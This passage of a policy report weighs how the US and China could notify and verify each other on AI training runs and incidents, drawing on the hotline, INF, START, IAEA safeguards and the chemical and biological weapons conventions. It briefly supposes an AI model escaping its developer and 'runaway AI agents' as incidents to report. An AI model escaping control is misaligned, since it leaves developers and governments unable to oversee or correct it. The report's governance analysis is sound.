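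Their remedies also go further than the incident channel needs. They recommend compulsory testing and independent auditors for the United States, and a review of agencies' responsibilities for China. IFP wants a federal transparency law and at least $84 million a year for the testing centre. These reforms would help officials judge how serious an incident is, but a basic warning needs only a short deadline, a broad definition of an incident and an office that is staffed at night. A duty to report training runs could be just as simple, and each government could adopt one before the other agreed to anything.

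The table shows what each government could declare in early December 2026. The entry on Chinese data centres is partly inferred from the energy reviews China requires for large building projects.

| Fact | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run is planned or under way | Only if the company volunteers it | No published reporting duty; officials could ask |
| FLOP used in a finished run | Only if the company publishes or volunteers it | Same, or if officials ask |
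| Location and power supply of large data centres | Partly, from local permits and company announcements; no federal register | Probably for most new sites |
| Safety test results before release | For models that companies submit to CAISSI and other agencies | Security assessments of public services; no central tester for the most dangerous abilities |
| A serious AI incident | If the company volunteers it or California passes on a report | If a Chinese network is the victim; otherwise unclear |
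| Release of a new model to the public | Yes | Yes |

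## How did Washington and Moscow notify and inspect each other?

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other little more than to keep a telegraph line open. By 1988, American inspectors were living beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors beside an American one. The two governments reached that point through a series of agreements, most of which required a little more openness than the one before. No other pair of rivals has a comparable record, but nearly all of it concerns missiles, which inspectors can count. A training run is an activity, and the chips used for it may be running models for customers the following month.

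### Warnings before inspections

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, soon known as the hotline. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* required each government to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but it did not require either to send any. An annex settled the equipment, the cable route and the division of costs. Kennedy, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called the link "a limited but practical step forward".

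The US-China incident channel requires about as little of its parties as the Washington-Moscow hotline did, and nobody has published an equivalent of the hotline's 1963 annex for it. The hotline was still useful. War on the Rocks (2026) recounts that Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and that Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference by hackers. The 2016 message is the closest precedent for a warning about AI, because it concerned software and the two sides could dispute who was responsible.

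The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 addressed collisions and mock attacks between the US and Soviet navies. The two navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. They also had to broadcast warnings of dangerous activities, usually three to five days ahead, and exchange information through their naval attachés after an incident. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the talks' practical character and distance from politics.

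That suggests that the US-China talks, which trade officials have led so far, should include the people who test AI models and respond to intrusions. But both crews witness a collision at sea, so neither navy can deny it. When an AI model escapes, its developer may be the only one who could know, and may take days to find out, as OpenAI did after the July attack.

The 1988 agreement on missile launches is the nearest model for a notice about AI training. Washington and Moscow regularly test long-range missiles, and a test can look like the start of a war. They agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Negotiators had already drafted very similar clauses for START, a much larger treaty on long-range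 weapons that they finished in 1991. In mid-May 1988 the United States proposed making these clauses a separate agreement, according to a White House fact sheet in the Reagan Library (1988). The ministers signed the agreement on 31 May.

A training notice could be just as short, and diplomats could likewise separate it from a larger package. But governments would have less reason to agree to one. Each side wanted the other to know about its missile tests because an unannounced test might provoke a nuclear response, whereas nobody would mistake the start of a training run for an attack. Early-warning satellites also detect a missile within minutes of launch, so a government that skips a notice is caught immediately, but a training run can begin without any change an outsider would notice.

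Washington and Moscow send the launch notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed in 1987 to set up in their capitals. A protocol published by the United Nations lists what the centres transmit and allows the parties to change the list by agreement. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Washington and Beijing could likewise open an office for AI incidents now and add training notices later.

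### Satellites and the promise not to hide

Verification began in 1972 with SALT I, a pair of agreements that capped launchers for long-range missiles and limited missile defences. The Soviet Union rejected inspections because it feared espionage (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Each side therefore relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors, for example by jamming a satellite, and not to deliberately conceal what the agreements covered, for example by draping nets over missiles.

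SALT I could be verified because it limited things that satellites could see, such as missile silos, which are large concrete shafts that take months to build. It did not limit the number of warheads inside each missile, which satellites could not see.

The United States and China could copy the non-interference promise almost word for word and apply it to large data centres. Satellite images can show a data centre's building, power supply and cooling equipment, but not what its chips are computing. Satellites alone would therefore be much better for checking declared sites than declared training runs.

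### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Soviet Union accepted inspectors in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles' locations and dimensions, kept the list up to date, and reported when it destroyed missiles. Inspectors then visited the declared sites, mostly to count items and measure their length. Each side still relied on satellites and spies to look for undeclared missiles.

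The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk needed constant monitoring, not just visits, because workers there still assembled a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. About 30 American monitors lived next door and watched the fence and gates around the clock, but never entered the plant. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, where the Americans measured, weighed or, if necessary, X-rayed it. Soviet monitors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah. The two governments dropped this kind of monitoring from their last treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

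Monitors at a gate could track AI chips, which have to enter and leave a data centre by truck, but not the model itself, because its weights can leave over a network. The INF Treaty was also simpler to enforce than a reporting agreement would be. It banned the whole class of missile, so a single one found anywhere was a violation. Under a reporting agreement, an inspector who found a large training run would still have to establish whether anyone had declared it.

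### From counting launchers to counting warheads

START I, signed in 1991, allowed inspections of the long-range missiles and bombers that both countries relied on most. Each side had to declare the number and type of its weapons base by base. Baker explains that this detail helps to catch lies because one visit can disprove a false figure for a single base, while disproving a false national total requires knowing about many bases. Similarly, a government that declares only "four large training runs this year" is much harder to catch lying than one that has to give the dates, site and number of chips for each.

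START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of launcher, so inspectors could count launchers to get an upper limit on warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. An AI agreement could similarly attribute to each data centre the most computation its chips could perform. By the H100 arithmetic used earlier, a site with 100,000 of those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 29 days, or twelve a year. But the site might spend the whole year on inference, so the upper limit would be almost useless as a count of training runs.

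Neither government gave the other unconditional access. START I let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, because inspectors who knew where the missiles were could have made them easier to destroy. SORT, a short treaty the two presidents signed in 2002, had no verification measures of its own and relied on START I's. US intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify compliance with SORT once START I had lapsed.

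New START, in force from February 2011, replaced the attributed numbers with a direct count. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and the two exchanged figures on their forces twice a year. In March 2022, Russia declared 1,474 warheads on 526 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Between exchanges, they notified each other of changes, such as a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours.

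Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of one type and eight of another, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The first type covered bases with deployed weapons, and the second covered sites with only non-deployed ones. Both countries used all 18 in 2011, according to the department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2023, the department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications, an average of between five and six notifications a day over twelve years.

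### One inspection, from declaration to count

Suppose Russia has declared 30 deployed missiles at a base, each with its own identifying number. The United States gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten inspectors is coming, but names the base only after the team has landed in Russia. Russia must then stop moving missiles at the base and take the inspectors there.

At the base, the Russians tell the American inspectors how many warheads each missile carries. The inspectors then choose a missile, say the one in silo 17, with a declared load of four. The Russians put soft covers over its warheads to hide their design, then open the missile's front end so the inspectors can count them. If the inspectors count six instead of four, the declaration for that missile is false. The Arms Control Association reported in 2011 that the two countries were exchanging actual warhead loadings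 for the first time, and that inspectors could check them on any missile they picked at random.

Inspectors would probably have caught significant cheating fairly soon, even though they picked only one missile out of 30 each time. If Russia had overloaded a tenth of all its missiles, one random pick would have had a 10% chance of finding an overloaded missile. Ten picks would have had a 65% chance (1 - 0.9^10), and twenty picks, over two years, would have had an 88% chance.

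Random selection would also work for AI, because an inspector could pick one declared run, or one week of it, after the other side had committed to the details. The inspector would have less reliable evidence to examine, however. A missile stays in its silo with its warheads attached while the team travels, but chips retain no comparable trace of last month's work, and an operator who keeps records can also falsify them. Inspectors who counted the chips would learn how large a run the site could complete, but not whether it had completed one.

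### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1988 the two governments tested inspection methods together before they had agreed on the rules for using them. They wanted to rescue the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons but which the US Senate had never approved. Washington estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, and by some estimates several had exceeded the limit. But the hard rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk transmits these waves better than the ground in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger there. Experts disagreed about how much to correct for this.

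The Joint Verification Experiment let each side measure one of the other's explosions at close range. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. The two sides also took seismic measurements, the method Moscow preferred, which could keep foreigners further from the device.

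Each side could now calibrate its seismic estimates against a well-measured explosion at the other's site, and each had seen what the visitors' equipment could pick up. In June 1990 they signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods, with on-site measurement for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, and it entered into force that December. Greatly improved relations between the two countries also contributed, but verification had been the main American objection, and the experiment answered it with data and with procedures that both sides had tried.

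The United States and China could do something similar with AI before they agree to disclose anything. Each could train a small model of no commercial value on a few hundred chips, issue one true declaration and one false one, and find out whether the other's engineers could tell them apart and what else those engineers learned. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. It cautions that existing methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. In one respect the engineers would have a harder task than the nuclear scientists of 1988, who could measure the size of an explosion directly with a cable. The engineers would have to infer the size of a training run from electricity use, data traffic or records.

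### How the agreements ended

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a single missile. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile at a forbidden range, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, so the Americans depended on remote sensors and other intelligence. Baker tentatively judges that these were adequate. But detecting the missile did not make Russia give it up, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

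The way Russia allegedly cheated matters for any training threshold. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and then over short distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed both kinds of test in some circumstances, but Coats said that combining them let Russia develop a banned weapon. An AI developer could similarly split one large run into several, each below the threshold, so a reporting rule would have to say when several runs count as one.

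New START failed more gradually. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked inspections, and in November it postponed a meeting of the commission where the two sides settled disputes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, and the data exchanges and notifications stopped. The United States responded by withholding its own notifications and inspection access. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) states that Washington could not certify Russia's compliance.

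The war in Ukraine was unrelated to how well the inspections worked. A US-China agreement would face the same risk from a crisis over Taiwan, and China has already broken off nuclear talks because of American arms sales to the island.

The 1988 launch notices survived all this. The U.S. State Department (2023) confirmed that it was still sending them to Russia after cutting back on New START, and Moscow said it would also keep to the 1988 agreement. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) counts advance notice of launches among the most important tools now available for reducing nuclear risk. Each side keeps sending the notices, however bad relations are, because it does not want the other to misread a test. Warnings about runaway AI agents could last for the same reason, but notices of training runs would probably be among the first to stop in a crisis.

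New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps either country's long-range nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The two countries' promise under the treaty not to interfere with each other's satellites has also lapsed, as CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* notes.

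Washington now wants a broader agreement that covers China's growing arsenal. In February a Chinese ambassador replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In his remarks Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. If that was deliberate, it is a small opening, but China took part in none of the bilateral agreements described here. Its officials have no equivalent of the American and Russian routine of exchanging data on nuclear forces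 and escorting each other's inspectors around missile bases.

### Baker's case for optimism

Baker's 2023 paper is the most detailed attempt to apply this record to AI. He expects three main obstacles to verifying rules on large training runs: secrecy, cost, and the lack of precedents and legal powers. For each, he looks for a nuclear agreement under which states accepted a burden at least as heavy. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, for instance, but the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. He concludes that, with the right preparations, AI verification would face only the kinds of problems that nuclear negotiators solved.

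Some of his evidence is strong. In the three treaties with extensive inspections (INF, START I and New START), he finds only one case in which either government accused the other of a serious secret violation, the Russian cruise missile. He also finds that the most intrusive systems all grew out of weaker ones, which supports starting with a modest reporting agreement. But he acknowledges that neither side is known to have attempted the worst violation, a force far above the limits, so nobody knows whether the inspections would have caught it in time.

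Baker also considers the obstacles one at a time, but an AI agreement would face them all at once, in buildings that belong to private companies. Unlike missile bases, these buildings earn revenue and hold customers' data that an inspector might see. Baker thought states would be less willing to pay for verification of AI because they gave its dangers a low priority. That priority has risen since he wrote, at least in what the two presidents say.

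The preparations are the weakest part of the argument, because the most important one is a technology that did not exist when Baker wrote. Under New START, a soft cover was enough to hide a warhead's design while inspectors counted it. Inspectors of a training run would need a way to confirm how much computation the chips did, and for what purpose, without exposing the model's weights or the developer's code.

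## What do inspections of nuclear, chemical and biological industry show?

Private companies own most of the data centres where developers train large AI models, so treaties that cover civilian industry are a closer precedent than treaties about missile bases. Governments have tried to write such treaties for nuclear energy, chemicals and biology. Inspectors still check compliance with the nuclear and chemical treaties, but nobody checks compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

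### Bookkeeping for plutonium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only selected facilities to IAEA inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The US and Chinese governments therefore have some experience of admitting international inspectors to nuclear sites.

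The main method is material accountancy, which resembles a stock check in a warehouse. The operator measures its nuclear material and keeps records, and the state declares the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the records with the declaration, count items, weigh containers and take samples. They also seal stored material and install cameras, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. At the end of each period they draw up a balance:

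- missing material = opening stock + receipts - shipments - closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg, it should have 510 kg left. If it measures only 507 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, how alarming that is depends on the form of the material. If the material consists of separate, identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. Some difference is normal for powders and liquids, because no measurement is exact.

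The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first.

Inspectors also have to detect missing nuclear material in time to act. The standard detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use, three months if it is still inside spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, so a monthly check could come too late.

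### Why large plants are harder to check

Measurement errors grow with the amount of material a plant handles, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, applies this to Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. A significant quantity is about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through the plant annually, while the typical measurement error is about 1%. Lyman, a critic of the plutonium industry, cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology:

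- smallest detectable loss = 3.29 x measurement error x throughput
- 3.29 x 1% x about 7,500 kg = 246 kg

The factor 3.29 comes from requiring a 95% chance of detecting a loss and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The result is more than 30 significant quantities.

More frequent balances would make smaller losses detectable. With a weekly balance, the throughput in the formula falls to about 144 kg and the detectable loss to about 5 kg. But a full stock check takes about a week, so operators have to estimate much of the material while the plant is running. Thorp, a British plant, supposedly had such a system when a pipe began leaking. The leak released liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The plant's accountants noticed before its safety staff did. At a Japanese fuel factory, where 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, the operator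 spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment to get the figure below 10 kg.

Nobody has shown that a state took plutonium in either case. Lyman's figures cover only accountancy, and a thief would also have to get past seals and cameras. But the figures show that even inspectors with full access and a cooperative operator cannot always rule out a significant loss.

### What Iraq hid and Iran stopped showing

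Iraq accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

Until then, the IAEA had mainly checked whether states' declarations were correct, but after Iraq it also had to check whether they were complete. In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen its inspections, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can accept on top of their existing one. A state that accepts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces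 with cotton cloths to look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal undeclared work.

If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared activity, it can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It has reached this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63 that have accepted the protocol, according to a statement published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

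Iran shows how quickly this knowledge can go out of date. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors and Iran suspended cooperation. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that at the time of the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or about ten significant quantities. The goal is to check such material within one month, but five months later inspectors had still not been able to do so. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026).

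The attacks damaged seven declared Iranian facilities that contained nuclear material. The best known had been public for years, so the declarations may have made no difference to the attackers. But a government asked to list its largest data centres might still think of Iran and worry that the list could help an attacker.

### Are chips the fissile material of AI?

Proposals for an international AI agency often take the IAEA as their model and treat AI chips as the equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are in one respect easier to check than plutonium powder, because inspectors can count them and should find none missing.

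Inspectors would not have to count every chip, either. The IAEA has a formula for how many items to check at random:

- items to check = N x (1 - b^(1/D))

If a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing or replaced by dummies, inspectors need to check only about 230 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of these. This assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves and can recognise a dummy.

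But inspectors cannot tell by counting chips whether their use has changed. An operator can switch them from answering customers' questions to training a new model within minutes, without moving any of them. Someone who steals plutonium has to remove it from the building to make it into bomb parts, which can leave a shortage that inspectors can measure.

Uranium centrifuges are a better comparison. They can make fuel for power stations, but an operator can reconfigure them to make material for bombs, so inspectors need to know what the machines are producing as well as how many there are. The IAEA checks this with a procedure that also protects the machines' design. Inspectors enter the centrifuge hall at short notice, look around, measure radiation, take wipe samples and check seals.

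AI chips are comparable to centrifuges, but AI training produces no equivalent of enriched uranium, which is scarce, heavy and detectable from tiny particles. A training run produces a file, and a wipe sample from a chip would show no trace of it.

Inspectors could instead keep accounts of computation, by adding up a data centre's declared work and comparing it with what its chips could have done. Whether this would work depends heavily on the compute threshold. By the earlier arithmetic, 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 x 10^27 FLOP a year. If the accounts had the same 1% error as plutonium measurements, the IAEA's old formula would give a smallest detectable discrepancy of about 4 x 10^25 FLOP. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would be detectable, but about 40 runs of 10^24 FLOP, the lower threshold that Ord considers, could go undetected.

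The 1% error is borrowed from plutonium accounting, because nobody has established how accurate accounts of computing would be. If the error were 2.5%, even a training run of 10^26 FLOP could escape notice. Chip utilisation also varies, as it did in Meta's run, so inspectors would do better to account for hours of chip use than for FLOP.

A lower threshold also brings many more sites under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and to allow no more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about five years for such a run, so the limit is a cautious equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. But 16 chips fit into two ordinary servers, which are more common than anything the IAEA has had to look for.

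How often inspectors need to check a site depends on its size. Monthly visits would catch a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP in progress, but a site with a million H100s could finish one in about three days. At the largest sites, inspectors would therefore need instruments that record continuously, or records that the operator can't change afterwards. The IAEA uses a similar method at some fuel factories, where operators submit data almost as they produce it and inspectors visit at random to check the data against the plant.

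*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that governments could not verify rules on data centre computations if they introduced them today, but could probably do so after five years of serious work.

### Routine visits to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons whose ingredients are ordinary industrial goods. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. Thiodiglycol is used in inks but can be turned into mustard gas. The convention therefore bans chemicals according to their purpose and sorts the riskiest into three lists, called schedules. The first contains weapons such as sarin, the second covers chemicals with limited commercial use, and the third covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

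Companies must report what they make to their own government, which declares it every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The reporting threshold depends on the chemical, and is one tonne a year for most chemicals on the second list and 30 tonnes for those on the third. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals must also report, because they might be able to switch to making weapons.

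Inspectors give 48 hours' notice for plants that handle chemicals on the second list and may stay for up to four days. For less sensitive plants, they give five days' notice and normally stay for one day. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year and had roughly 5,000 sites it could visit. At that rate it would inspect the average site about once every 20 years, though it visits riskier plants more often.

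Large data centres would need far more attention than that, but there are far fewer of them. The tiered system would transfer well to data centres. A government could report small sites once a year in a few lines, and accept instruments and regular visits only at sites that could complete a very large training run within weeks.

### Managed access and the inspection nobody requests

Any member can also ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state learns which site is involved at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. After they arrive, it may take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter, but the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site while they wait.

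Inside, the host may use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to the convention. It may remove papers, cover equipment, limit inspectors to some rooms that they pick at random, and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. Restricting the analysis works especially well because inspectors can check for weapons without learning the recipe for a company's new drug.

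Two of these rules would cause trouble in a data centre. The convention lets the host log off computers and switch off displays, which hides very little of importance at a chemical plant but would hide what inspectors came to see at a data centre. The 108 hours are also far too long, because a developer could stop a training run, copy the weights elsewhere and wipe the disks in an afternoon. Few chemical plant managers could remove every trace of their chemicals in 108 hours, because chemicals soak into pipes and concrete.

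No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention but never requested a challenge inspection of either. A government that requests one may have to reveal secret intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. The accused state may also request an inspection in return. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but it is hard to tell how much after so long without one.

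American law weakens inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention further. When Congress put the convention into effect in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. Congress might well demand the same exception for data centres that work for the military or intelligence agencies.

### Why chemical companies agreed

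The main American industry association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported the convention and spent years helping negotiators write it. Its members did not want the public to associate them with poison gas after Western companies had supplied ingredients for the chemical weapons that Iraq used in the 1980s. They also expected some kind of rules and wanted to influence them.

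Governments and companies held trial inspections at working plants before the Chemical Weapons Convention was finished. During the trials, managers could see what an inspector might learn and propose protections, and the negotiators added detailed rules on confidential information.

Companies also supported the convention because it restricts chemical trade with states that haven't joined, so American exporters risked losing sales if the Senate rejected it. The association estimated that they could lose $600 million a year. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, days before it took effect.

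AI companies have a similar interest in their reputation, especially since the attack on Hugging Face, and they could take part in trial inspections as chemical companies did. The trade incentive would be harder to reproduce. Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips to China for strategic reasons and would be reluctant to offer them as a reward for openness. AI companies also have more to lose from a leak, because stolen weights are ready to use, whereas a competitor that learns part of a chemical process still has to build a factory.

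### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. By June 2014, ships had taken the last of the declared chemicals out of the country for destruction.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme was incomplete. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. By then, OPCW specialists had spent three years questioning Syria about gaps in its declaration, partly because their samples contained traces of undeclared chemicals. Syria changed its account repeatedly. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the specialists had raised were still open. In 2025 the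 OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites connected with the programme, several times the number Syria had declared.

The agreement still removed a large stockpile from a country at war, and the false declaration gave inspectors specific claims to disprove. But they found the gaps through chemical traces, documents and interviews, and of these, only documents and interviews would help reveal a hidden training run. Even after inspectors had proof and the other members suspended Syria's right to vote in 2021, its government did not give a full account.

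### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it set up no body to inspect for violations. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union, one of the three states entrusted with keeping the treaty documents, expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain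 in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

Satellites had photographed many of the buildings, but an anthrax factory looks much like a vaccine factory. Data centres present the same difficulty, so in both fields an employee who talks may be more useful than satellite images.

### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

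American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. They said that thousands of sites could make biological weapons, that a secret programme would hide at an undeclared one, and that a visit to a declared site would prove little. Supporters, including many European governments, replied that the protocol was meant to deter cheats and make suspicious activity easier to question, not to provide certainty. They added that the United States had helped to weaken the rules on visits that it now called ineffective.

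The second objection was that visitors might learn the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against biological attack. Supporters pointed out that the host would control access and that chemical companies had faced stricter inspections for four years. The US government also feared that other members would use the protocol to attack Western export controls on biological equipment. Supporters answered that each government would still decide on its own exports.

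The Americans had a good case on detection. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the Pentagon had bought commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in Nevada to find out whether anyone would notice. The factory produced only harmless bacteria, but it showed how little a secret programme needs. The project also supports the opposing case, because a foreign government that discovered it could easily have taken it for a violation, and a declaration might have prevented that. The American case on secrecy was weaker, because managed access, which Washington had already accepted for chemicals, offered a way to protect secrets.

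How far the detection argument applies to AI again depends on the compute threshold. Few places could hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but searching for a run of 10^24 FLOP would be more like searching for a biological weapons plant.

Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have also promised to send each other annual reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody checks the reports, and in most years fewer than half of the members have sent one. This is the closest existing parallel to an AI agreement that relies on disclosure alone. Two governments could hold each other to a deadline more easily than the convention's more than 180 members can, because each would notice at once if the other's report didn't arrive. However, they would have no better way than those members of knowing whether a report was true.

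## Why do rivals so rarely accept inspection?

The two main American objections to the biological weapons protocol were that visits would catch too few cheats and expose too many secrets. More intrusive visits would have eased the first problem but worsened the second. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this tradeoff is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

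The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. Two rivals could both spend less and keep the same balance of power, but they rarely do. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain this, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states usually refuse inspection.

### Detection and exposure

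In the model, one state might arm and a second state wants to know whether it is doing so. They bargain over a dispute, such as one about territory, in repeated rounds. In each round, the second state either makes an offer or takes a costly step of its own, such as an attack, sanctions or a matching weapons programme. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm in secret, which costs money and may fail.

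A state has some chance of detecting a rival's secret arming with satellites and spies, and a better chance if the rival allows inspections. But inspectors see more than the weapons they came to check, and what they learn also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Detection must be likely enough that secret arming does not pay. And the inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its side of the bargain. A deal is possible only if:

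- monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ monitoring the host can safely allow

In the model, states reach an agreement without inspections if satellites and spies provide enough monitoring. If they do not, states agree to inspections when these would reveal little of value beyond compliance, and reach no agreement when inspections would reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

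In the model, distrust prevents an agreement only when inspection is also dangerous to the host. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, the host could safely allow as much monitoring as the other side wanted, so the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

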